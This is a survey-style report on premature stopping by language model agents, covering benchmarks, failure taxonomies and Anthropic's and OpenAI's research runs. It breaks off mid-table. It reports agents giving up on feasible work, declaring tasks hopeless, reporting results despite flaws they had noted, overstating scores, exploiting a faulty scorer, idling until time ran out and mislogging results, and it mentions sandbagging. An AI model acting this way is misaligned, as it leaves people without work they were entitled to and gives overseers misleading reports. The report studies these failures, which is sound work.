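# Why language model agents stop too early, and what prompting and human guidance change

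## How an agent's run ends, and when the end is too early

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results until the task ends. Companies and researchers now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as software repair, data analysis and open problems in mathematics. Agents often stop working on these jobs when they could still get a better result. They declare the problem impossible, submit weak work, or report a conclusion even though they have already written down a flaw in it.

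Premature stopping means ending a run, or accepting its result as final, when continuing within the budget could have given a clearly better result. A run is an agent's single attempt at a task, from first instruction to final output. The budget is the limit on the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time, money or feedback requests that the attempt may use. Premature stopping is difficult to study mainly because the definition compares what happened with what could have happened if the run had continued.

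### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user.

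Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up a sorting program. The model first outputs a request to open the file, then a request to edit it and run a timing test. After receiving the test result, it outputs only the sentence "The program now runs 12% faster." The run ends there, even if a 50% speed-up was possible.

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment. The context grows with every round, because each query contains the history so far. In Codex, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version before the context reaches its maximum size. Bolin calls this process compaction.

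In each round, the model can write either another tool call or a closing message. Which one it writes depends on its training and its context, including any instructions about when to finish. In the basic loop that Bolin describes, the closing message ends the turn without a separate check that the task is done.

Training can directly change when a model stops. In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron treat the decision to "stop asking and start acting" as a comparison between the expected value of continuing and the value of answering now. They report that off-the-shelf models often ask too little or too much. Their method, CaRT, labels existing reasoning examples by whether the information gathered so far is enough, then fine-tunes a model on them so that it learns when to stop. They demonstrate it in simulated medical diagnosis conversations, where it is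 much clearer than in research what counts as enough information.

A user can also put an agent back to work after it has said it is finished. When a Codex user replies to the closing message, the harness appends the reply to the history and restarts the loop, with the earlier work, or a compacted version of it, still in context.

### Three ways for a run to end

The model can end the run by sending a final message or by calling a tool whose only function is to submit. The run can also end because the harness cuts it off under a rule, such as a cap on the number of rounds, or because the budget runs out. These last two overlap, since the harness usually enforces the budget, but in both cases the model doesn't choose when to stop.

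Developers can usually tell these cases apart from the record. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists separate codes for a response that Claude completed "naturally", a tool call, a token limit, an iteration limit and a refusal. "Naturally" here means only that the model finished writing. A second Anthropic page, *Stop reasons*, explains that when a run hits a limit on turns, the last recorded code may still be the one for a tool call. In that case, the harness stopped the model while it was still working.

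In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) count how agents' runs ended. They gave each agent millions of items to process, such as pairs of shopping queries and products to grade for relevance, with a budget of ten hours and five million tokens. (Output tokens counted double and cached input tokens counted a tenth, to reflect what each costs.) Sending every item to the model would have far exceeded the token budget, so each agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. Ten models tried three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent called the tool that marks the task complete. The harness stopped the other 21 when the tokens ran out, and eight of those had not delivered the required answer file.

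How often an agent ends its own run depends a good deal on its design. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches stored records for the evidence a question needs, and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient or after 20 rounds. On three of the four benchmarks, at least 82.8% of its searches ended within five rounds, and on all four it ran out of rounds in at most 4.7% of cases. The paper warns that an agent's decision that it has enough evidence does not guarantee that it found everything, and this applies to agents generally. The harness in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) largely takes the stopping decision away from the model. After a first valid answer, it generally keeps exploring alternatives until the budget runs out. If there is no answer when resources run low, it forces the model to write one from the evidence it has.

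### Telling an early end from a reasonable one

Sometimes a single run is enough to show that further work would have helped. In one run that Sonthalia and colleagues report, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of about 2.6 million query-product pairs. The file-reading tool displayed the first 49 lines with a warning that more followed. The agent treated those 49 lines as the whole workload, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

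Most cases are less clear, because an agent that stops with budget left may have been right to stop. It should stop if it has solved the task and, arguably, if it has no prospect of solving it. *BAGEN* (2026), which examines whether agents are aware of their budgets, tests a policy of ending a run as soon as the model predicts that the task is infeasible. The policy can stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or continue one that will fail (a false continue). Across models, it saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most and also had the highest false-abort rate, 6.6%. A model's feasibility belief (its working estimate of whether the task can be done) is therefore informative, but acting on it also ends some runs that would have succeeded.

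Calling a stop a false abort requires knowing how the run would have continued. That usually becomes clear only later, if at all, when a person tells the agent to continue and it does better, a fresh run goes further, or somebody else solves the problem. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, this time with the cut-off disabled. On a task of detecting machine-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the mean score of Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT 5.6 Sol, grading product relevance, gained only 0.074 and still scored about half of what it does when it grades items one at a time. These were new runs, with only two per model and task, so luck may account for part of either change. There is no such comparison for the 39 runs that the agents ended themselves, so it is unknown how many of those stops were premature.

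The literature on agent failures tends to sidestep the problem by checking the output against the instructions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and list "Stopping Too Early" as one of 36 types of exception, which can arise while an agent plans or while it executes. A formal version comes from Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, who built a tool that locates the decisive error in a failed run. Their test for premature termination goes as follows. Take the last step of the run. Collect from the history whatever end conditions the instructions set, along with any required format. Then ask a judge, typically another language model, whether the final output meets them. If it does not, the agent terminated prematurely. (They also define the opposite error, a "termination miss", in which the agent has given its final answer and keeps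 acting anyway.)

Anyone can apply this test using only the record of the run, but it suits research tasks poorly. If the instruction is to "improve the known bound", an agent that stops after a trivial improvement passes, however much more it could have achieved. An agent that spends its entire budget on honest attempts and fails would count as having terminated prematurely. The test agrees with the comparative definition only where the instructions say clearly what counts as finished and the agent could have got there. Bi and colleagues' test data largely satisfy the second condition, because the researchers made them by injecting faults, including premature termination, into successful runs.

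### Four forms, and three things that resemble them

Suppose a mathematician asks an agent to prove a statement for every whole number. The agent may not attempt a proof, and instead reply that the problem is open, summarize what others have done, and stop. Or it may start a proof and quit when its first approach runs into an obstacle. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "premature termination" for roughly the second case only, giving up at the first sign of difficulty during execution. This report uses the term more broadly.

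An agent may also submit a partial result as final. For example, it might prove a statement only for even numbers, or show that it would follow from another unproven statement, and present this as the answer. A partial result can be worth having, but stopping there is premature when the agent could have achieved more.

In the remaining form, the agent notes a flaw in its result but reports the result anyway. Fei and colleagues call this "uncorrected self-awareness". In one of their cases, the task was to forecast heating and cooling loads. When the agent reviewed its own work, it found that its baseline, the reference method for comparison, was broken. One line of code would have fixed the baseline, but the agent left it as it was and opened the abstract of its report with the claim that depended on it. An agent like this may have used plenty of its budget by then, but it stopped before making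 the repair.

Weak output can have causes other than stopping too early. One is inability, where no amount of further work by this agent would help. Giving the agent more room to work or prompting it further can test for this, but a failure to improve only suggests inability, since a different prompt, such as one offering a better idea, might have worked. Another cause is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this to appear less capable in a test, for example. From outside, a sandbagged run and an early stop can look identical.

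The third is exploiting a faulty scorer. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to learn to solve a class of differential equations from training examples. The documentation happened to state the exact solution of one equation, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and got an error close to zero. It skipped work, but more effort would not have raised its score by any useful amount, so the test needs repair.

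### How much an agent uses, and how much it gets for it

Even when a better result was clearly possible, an agent with a poor score may have worked badly to the end rather than stopped early. Experiments on optimisation tasks provide a useful distinction between propensity, which is how much of its budget an agent uses, and efficiency, which is how much it achieves with each unit of budget.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Two agents work on the same task, which is scored from 0 to 100, and each can make up to 100 feedback queries.

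| | Queries used | Average gain per query | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 2 points | 40 |
| Agent B | 100 | 0.4 points | 40 |

A and B tie on a leaderboard. Telling an agent to keep going might help A, but it cannot help B, which has no queries left. If A continued for another 20 queries at half its earlier rate, it would reach 60. B can only improve by getting more out of each query, and at 0.8 points per query it would have finished on 80.

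Whether A stopped too early depends on what more queries would have earned, possibly with a new approach. The average over its first twenty queries is a weak guide to that, because A may have earned all 40 points in the first ten and none in the next ten.

Real runs mix the two problems. Sonthalia and colleagues describe two attempts by Sonnet 5 at extracting product attributes. In both, the agent ran a small off-the-shelf model over the whole workload without training it for the task. One run used 4.68 million tokens and scored 0.194; the other used 1.00 million and scored 0.113. Sonnet 5 scores 0.444 when it answers the items itself, one at a time. The second run left four-fifths of its budget unused, but the first run's result suggests that using more tokens on the same method would still have left its score well below 0.444.

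An agent can also give up on part of a task while its run continues. In a case from Fei and colleagues, an agent's score was the average over six sub-problems. Five ranged from about −2.4 to +0.9, and the sixth was at −12.1, which the agent identified in its log as the dominant one. After one failed attempt, the agent wrote that this sub-problem was limited by the data. It spent its remaining effort on another sub-problem where it already beat the reference, raising that score from +0.38 to +0.79. The average moved from −2.03 to −1.96, whereas halving the deficit on the sixth would have raised it by about a full point. Budget use alone would not reveal this problem, because the agent's low efficiency came from dropping the sub-problem that mattered most.

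### What an observer can see of the decision

Many models generate a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards an answer, before they act or reply. The trace would be the natural place to look for why an agent stopped, but developers may show it, summarise it or hide it. In the Codex session data that Bolin prints, a reasoning step arrives as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt but the user cannot read. People who use commercial models often have only the tool calls, the files, the final message and perhaps such a summary.

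That limits which forms an outsider can recognise. A refusal to try is visible in the final message, but a flaw the agent noticed is visible only if the agent wrote it down where an outsider can read it, and an intention to hold back may not appear anywhere. Summaries can also be hard to reconcile with what the agent does next. In one of the runs that Sonthalia and colleagues' harness cut off, OpenAI's summary of the reasoning described GPT 5.6 Sol as "keeping an eye on the budget to ensure I don't exceed it". The agent then launched a script to label thousands of samples, one call after another, and soon ran out of budget. The summary doesn't show whether the model misjudged how much of the budget the script would use or never estimated it.

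## How often research agents stop early or accept flawed results

The largest count of these failures comes from Fei and colleagues, who gave 100 research tasks to eight agents and labelled what went wrong in the resulting 800 runs. Reporting a result despite a severe flaw that the agent had already written down was about five times as common as giving up early. The reliability of these numbers depends on how the researchers set up and judged the runs.

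### From published paper to labelled run

Fei and colleagues built the tasks in AutoResearchEval from published papers. They started with 5,878 candidates and kept 100 whose question an agent could investigate on a computer. The agent sees what the field believed before the paper appeared and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's conclusions. Seventy tasks are open-ended, such as determining whether volcanic ash can bury enough soil carbon to offset the carbon dioxide from the eruption. In the other 30, the agent tries to improve on a score, such as the best published result.

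Each of the eight agents pairs a model with a harness. Six models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for software work. GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. Every agent tried every task once, with a four-hour limit, and had to work through six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing its own report. The average run took 92 steps.

Another agent, built on Claude Opus 5, then judges the run. It receives the log, the code, the data files and the final report, and it can rerun small calculations when a number looks suspicious. It writes a long critique and must support each issue with evidence, such as a line number in the log. A simple program checks the critique and requests a new one if it is too thin. In a second pass, a model matches each issue to one of 45 failure patterns, or to none. A pattern counts as a "hit" if the judging agent presents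 the failure as established, and as "partial" if it raises the failure with reservations.

To check the judge, three experts labelled 50 of the runs. The judge's agreement with them on individual patterns had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A single query to a language model that saw only the transcript reached 0.53. The experts had refined the pattern definitions on the same 50 runs, which may have inflated the judge's score. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each pattern, so readers can't tell how reliably the judge identifies early stopping.

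### Known flaws and early exits

"Uncorrected self-awareness", or reporting a result despite a known flaw, was the most common of the 45 patterns, with a hit in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). "Premature termination", which the taxonomy defines narrowly as giving up at the first difficulty, was a hit in 129 runs (16.1%) and partial in another 108.

Fei and colleagues also sort the patterns into four groups by cause, and both of these patterns fall into the group for shallow reasoning and failure to adapt. Within that group, premature termination, local optimisation (tuning minor settings instead of trying something different) and anchoring (sticking with a failed approach) together account for 11% of the hits. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of hits, whereas 82.5% is a share of runs and should be compared with 16.1%.

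The two patterns also differ in how much they depend on the model. Each model had 100 runs, so these counts are also percentages:

| Model | Premature termination | Uncorrected self-awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 84 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 60 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 23 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 | 87 |

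GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, accounts for a third of premature terminations. Without it, the rate falls to 12%. Each model ran in only one harness, so Codex, the harness used for GPT-5 mini, may have contributed to its count. Uncorrected flaws are common in every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a lower figure, but it may not have repaired more of its flaws, because an agent that fails to find its flaws also avoids this label.

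The 82.5% partly reflects how the researchers set up the task. Their published prompt has the agent finish its report and then add a peer review naming the weakest point in its argument. The prompt calls for a hedged conclusion where the evidence is weak, but it includes no step for going back and doing more work. The judge had a rule to flag any flaw that the agent named but didn't correct, and the checking program normally required at least three issues about the self-review stage. An agent that followed the prompt could therefore easily get the label.

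Still, some of the flaws were serious. In one run, Opus 4.8 estimated how strongly a chemical system favours one mirror-image form of a molecule over the other. It found an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly 0.0 in a control. In its own review, it noted that the control gave zero because of how it had set up the sampling, and that individual estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol. But it called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the automatic scorer gave the run full marks.

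Reporting a flawed result is premature only if the agent could have repaired it within the budget. Fei and colleagues do not report how much budget was left, so neither count measures how often agents stopped too early. They say that pressure from the time and token limits may have caused some of the early terminations. They also treat every label in this group, including those behind the 82.5% and the 16.1%, as less certain than labels based on a concrete file, because the judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

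The premature termination label also leaves out some early exits. An agent that ends its literature search too soon gets the label "shallow search", which applied to 439 runs (54.9%). In another run, Qwen3.7 Max started a forecasting job in the background, told the user it would check the results later and asked what to work on next, but there was no user to answer. The harness killed the job and the run delivered nothing. The paper uses this run as an example of "environment interaction failure". Fei and colleagues attribute most of these patterns to a missing self-checking loop, but other explanations would fit their counts equally well.

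### Two runs that gave up

In the paper's example of premature termination, Qwen3.7 Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, less than half a percent of the time allowed. The agent wrote a hypothesis, an alternative it had rejected and a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong. It then said it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no code and delivered no result, although its instructions were to complete all six stages.

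Sonnet 5's run on the same task shows that Qwen3.7 Max could have gone much further. Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons and wrote a complete paper comparing private buyers with cooperatives. The judge called the paper hollow because the gap it found between the two followed directly from settings Sonnet 5 had chosen itself. The paper did not answer the research question either.

The second run is the one in which an agent gave up on the worst of six sub-problems after one failed attempt. The task was to recover physical parameters from the observed solutions of six partial differential equations, and a negative score meant doing worse than a reference method. The worst sub-problem was Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous material. The agent's log shows how three of the scores changed, with two of the sub-problems under the task's own short names:

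| Attempt | Average of all six | Darcy flow | 1dkdv | 2drddu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.04 | −56.5 | −2.73 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −3.24 | −15.7 | −2.73 | +0.38 |
| 3 | −2.63 | −15.7 | +0.93 | +0.38 |
| 4 | −2.03 | −12.1 | +0.93 | +0.38 |
| 5 | −1.96 | −12.1 | +0.93 | +0.79 |
| 6–7 | −1.96 | −12.1 | +0.93 | +0.79 |

The other three sub-problems stayed at +0.50, +0.50 and −2.38 throughout.

Most of the run's progress came from improvements on Darcy flow, which raised the average by 6.8 points at the second attempt and 0.6 at the fourth. Switching to 2drddu raised it by only 0.07, and the last two attempts added nothing. Moving the Darcy score from −12.1 to about −11.7 would have raised the average as much as the whole gain on 2drddu did. The agent also wrongly logged the sub-problem scoring −2.38 as one where it had beaten the reference. Matching the reference there would have added 0.4 to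 the average.

Fei and colleagues do not test the agent's claim that the data limited what was possible on Darcy flow. The reference method's large lead makes the claim doubtful, though it does not show that this agent could have found a better method in the time left. They present the run, oddly, as an example of missing baselines and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) rather than premature termination. An estimate of how often agents give up based on the 129 hits may therefore miss cases like this one.

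### Early evidence from web research

The evidence from 2025 mostly concerns agents that search the web. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* compares products from OpenAI and Perplexity on questions with known answers. In one test, the tools had to find the original source of a claim that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The claim appeared in a news article that credited the website CyberSeek. OpenAI's tool could not read CyberSeek's interactive map. It mentioned job-postings data from the company Lightcast, which was the right answer, but then gave up and named a different source. Perplexity's tool kept going and traced the claim to Lightcast.

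On another question, about excess deaths in the UK, Perplexity's tool ran essentially the same search six times without finding the answer. It needed to switch to a structured dataset, such as the one at Our World in Data. FutureSearch gives examples but no failure rates, and it compared early versions of these products.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also an old model by now. On a set of difficult Chinese-language search questions, the standard agent's accuracy levelled off at 30.7% once the budget reached 30, and it opened fewer than 0.1 web pages per question on average. With a harness that tracked the budget, accuracy reached 37.4% at a budget of 200. The standard agent therefore stopped somewhat short of what the same model could do.

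### Unused time in 2026

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents up to ten hours to improve a language model through further training, but most ended their runs well before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and even the best performer, GPT-5.2, left time unused. Newer models have replaced all three.

Later scores on the same leaderboard can hide how often an agent stops early. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that, according to a note on the entry for GPT-5.5, someone "manually prompted" the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

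Kirgis and colleagues also studied two long research runs of their own. In both, the agent spent less than half of its budget for model use, although it could check the remaining budget at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one of the runs, the agent considered and ruled out six approaches within the first 14 hours. It never changed its approach again, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. These are only two cases, but they are closer to real research than most benchmark tasks.

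On other benchmarks, agents mostly run out of time rather than stop early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents had 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, and 518 of the 660 unresolved runs (79%) reached that limit with the agent still working. Another 3% ended in harness errors, and in the remaining 18% or so, the agent stopped on its own. The runs that timed out were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. An agent has little chance to stop too early under such a tight limit, so early-stopping rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare without knowing their time limits.

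In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work and let them decide when to stop. Each of the 222 tasks had three different time requests. On the longest, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested time. Across all requests, it stopped early in 55% of runs, compared with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

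Many of those early stops were probably sensible, because the suite includes exam questions and other tasks with a definite answer, where extra time is of little use. Fable 5.1 adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, but it could still fall well short of the time requested. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 61 minutes when asked for 150. An agent can also run for the full time without working throughout. Of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, 14 appeared to finish the task and then sleep until the time was up.

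*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent measurement, covers newer models and harder tasks. It gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no passing score, so the agent has to decide when its work is good enough. Of the 2,912 attempts, 91% ended because the agent submitted its work. On average, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of the available time, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%. Inkling used the least, at 8%.

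The best model, Fable 5.2, got only 54.6% of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling, so there was usually room to improve. It is less clear that using the remaining time would have helped much. Cole and colleagues found that raising the time limit from half to full on five tasks added 10 points for Opus and Sol, but allowing another hour in a new run on two of those tasks added only half a point. Using more of the time also doesn't reliably lead to a better score, since Opus 5.5 (41.6%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (41.2%) scored almost the same.

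Fable 5.1 also took part, on the same tasks and in the same harness as Fable 5.2. It used 65% of the time allowed and scored 29.1%, while Fable 5.2 used 86% and scored 54.6%. The newer version stops later, but it may also be better at engineering, and these figures don't show how much each contributed to its higher score. They suggest that findings about early stopping go out of date within months.

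### Submitting work on thin evidence

The newer models still accept results that they have not checked well. Cole and colleagues let agents test their work on some cases and kept others hidden for the final score. On average, the models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases and, when asked to forecast those scores, overestimated them by 21 points. An agent that greatly overestimates its score has less reason to keep working.

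Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied what agents test before they submit. The agents wrote programs that play games, with no stated budget or deadline, and the researchers scored every version of each program on levels the agents had never seen. One game was a roguelike, in which a number called a seed determines the level. In 91% of sessions on this game, the agent never saw its program win at least 95% of a test batch. In 65 of the 91 sessions that agents ended themselves, the last round of tests contained no new seed. Agents also made 21 claims about how well their final programs would do, and 18 were too high.

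Working longer in the same way would rarely have helped much. With the strongest models, the programs reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25–40% of the session and improved little after that. In a separate experiment, Huang and Xiao replaced the agents' test levels with new ones partway through a session, and the success rate of the submitted programs rose by 12.4 points. Nine of the twelve pairs started ran to completion, and all nine showed a gain. At least on this game, agents could do better when they had new levels to test on.

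## Two research results obtained after telling the model not to settle

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a research result along with the instructions they had given the model. Anthropic's model first reported that there was nothing to find, and a researcher then sent it follow-up prompts, which are messages that ask an agent to continue or aim higher after it has stopped or drifted. OpenAI used persistence instructions, which tell an agent before the run not to stop early or return partial results. Both companies were reporting successes, so the cases show the instructions and what the agents did next, but not how often such instructions work.

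### Anthropic's first attempts on AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. Its 128-bit version, AES-128, scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds, partly to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company built a harness in which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could propose hypotheses and test them with experiments. The researcher then asked the model for an attack that improved on the best published work on AES.

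The first runs ended without a serious attempt. In its closing messages, Mythos wrote that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher in existence, and that for a different outcome "the target has to change". This guess had some basis, since AES has been a standard since 2001 and the seven-round attack that Mythos eventually improved had stood since 2013. But past work is only indirect evidence about what a new attempt would find, and Mythos used it as a reason not to try.

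The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and added that they need a good amount of prompting. In response, Mythos rewrote the harness instructions to call for genuinely novel ideas, and then found some new ideas for attacking six rounds.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* blurs who asked for "genuinely novel ideas". It describes the researcher encouraging the model to look for them. In Anthropic's account, the researcher had only told Mythos what was going wrong, and Mythos itself put that demand into the harness.

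### The move to seven rounds

The researcher sent four more messages of substance, typing errors included:

| When | What Mythos was doing | What the researcher wrote |
|---|---|---|
| After the new ideas | Working on six rounds | "why not do aes-128 r7?" |
| A few hours later | Searching for simple attacks | "we want to find new attacks" |
| The next morning | Proposing to switch to another cipher | "no we don't want to change the targets" |
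| That night | Still working | "we want proper research to find genuinly hard findings" |

None of these messages contains a cryptographic idea. Mythos was still working when they arrived, and it produced several hundred million tokens over three days, but it kept moving towards easier work. The agent that gave up on Darcy flow in Fei and colleagues' study did much the same.

The only technical decision in the messages was the move from six rounds to seven. The researcher's only stated reason was that the goal was to beat existing approaches. The choice may have mattered a good deal, because the best six-round attack dated from 2024 and the seven-round attack was eleven years older, so there may have been more left to find on seven rounds.

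### The run that found the key idea

About three days later, one run produced the idea behind the final attack. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is an account of that run. Mythos edited the account for clarity. According to Anthropic, it keeps every action but summarises the programs and their output. It is therefore better evidence of what the agent did than of how it reasoned at the time.

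The harness gave this agent the role of "inventor", with 24 hours and 30 processor cores. Its written brief still named six rounds as the target. Other agents in the harness had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks at six rounds, and none beat the best published attack on data, time or memory. An earlier group of agents had left twelve results that passed their checks, but none improved on published work, and many were proofs that some approach could not succeed.

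The brief treated all this as a reason to look for a different kind of attack, though an agent could easily have taken it as further evidence that AES was hopeless. The brief ruled out five known families of attack as the main approach, asked for a sixth, and suggested nine starting points, such as treating a set of inputs as an error-correcting code. The agent was to stay with one idea until it understood it fully. If the idea failed, the agent was to find out why before moving on, because the cause might suggest a better idea.

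Under the brief, a new mathematical object that showed structure through at least four rounds also counted as a success "even if it yields no attack", though this was only a partial result by the standard of the whole project. The inventor's report went to later agents instead of going out as the final answer, and they developed it into an attack.

The finished attack relies on a large precomputed table, so it belongs to one of the five families that the brief had ruled out. The brief called for something new without hinting at the answer, and its exclusion of this family pointed away from that attack.

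### What the later days added

The 2013 attack compares data from the cipher with a huge precomputed table, which requires trying all 256 values of one unknown byte of key material. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the byte.

The idea alone did not make the attack faster. By the count of Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the simplest way of computing the fingerprint gives a total of 2^99.7 steps (2 to the power of 99.7), against 2^99 for the 2013 attack. Each step here is the work of one AES encryption. Mythos then found cheaper ways to compute it:

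| Version of the attack | Steps | Compared with 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2013 | 2^99 | – |
| Möbius Bridge, simplest computation | 2^99.7 | About 1.6 times slower |
| With one optimisation | 2^91.4 | About 200 times faster |
| With three more | 2^89.3 | About 800 times faster |

If the project had ended when the idea appeared, it would have produced an interesting observation and a slower attack. A few more days of work turned the attack into an improvement, mostly through a single optimisation. By the end, Mythos had written about one billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

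The attack has no practical use because it needs 2^105 chosen messages, all encrypted under the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside walkthrough of the result, estimates that streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that data remains the bottleneck, so the attack's overall complexity has not improved. They also describe a version that trades data for memory and reduces the largest of the three requirements (data, time and memory) from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

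### Checking took longer than finding

Mythos took about a week to develop the attack. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Checking the claims and preparing the paper took several hundred hours.

Nobody can run the full attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested reduced versions of it. They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with 24-bit keys and recovered all eight keys they tried. On the real seven-round cipher, they recovered 50 keys out of 50 by taking two shortcuts. They built only the table entry that they knew would match, and they used the secret key to pick out the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to search for. They also wrote a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that gives an upper bound on how often random data would match the table. They write that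 a process in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

As of 30 July, two days after publication, the paper had not gone through peer review, and broad independent checking had only just begun.

Anthropic says Mythos made the discovery "almost entirely autonomously". That description fits the cryptographic work, since the researchers didn't supply the idea, the optimisations or the arguments for correctness. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* emphasises the researchers' role more, noting that the model "didn't independently decide to study AES or publish a result". The researchers also refused to let it change the target and decided when a finding was good enough. These are the decisions that an agent makes badly when it stops too early.

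### One agent rejects an idea and another develops it

Anthropic published a second attack the same day, this one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that data is authentic) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

Here, too, most of the guidance to Mythos was non-technical project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The person running the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK depends on.

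In this harness, several agents worked together and could message each other. Two of them looked into what became the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other kept working and found a way to exploit it. They continued exchanging messages until both agreed they had an effective attack.

The first agent wrongly rejected the idea, but this did no lasting harm because a second agent was working on the same idea and did not accept the rejection. An agent working alone might have dropped the idea for good. This is only one anecdote, and Anthropic does not report how often an agent's rejection was right, or how much work went into ideas that should have been dropped.

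Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could halve HAWK's security in bits. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show how to find one. So the idea that one agent called infeasible was the missing step in a known approach, and the earlier proof had already shown how much that step would weaken HAWK.

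The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and again cost roughly $100,000. The result was far easier to check than the AES one, because anyone can run the code against the smallest version and see whether it recovers the key. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also describes the finding as a weakness in HAWK, which researchers at the university helped to design.

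### OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

OpenAI's result is in graph theory. A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a closed loop that visits no vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles in which every edge of the graph appears exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces form a cycle double cover, because every edge lies between two faces.

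The conjecture is that every graph has such a cover unless it contains a bridge. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two, so it can't be part of any loop. Several mathematicians posed the problem independently in the 1970s, but Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old.

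In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had found a proof. The company released the full instructions as OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. They fall into six groups by function:

| Function | What OpenAI told the model |
|---|---|
| Assume success is possible | Take it that "a complete affirmative proof exists" |
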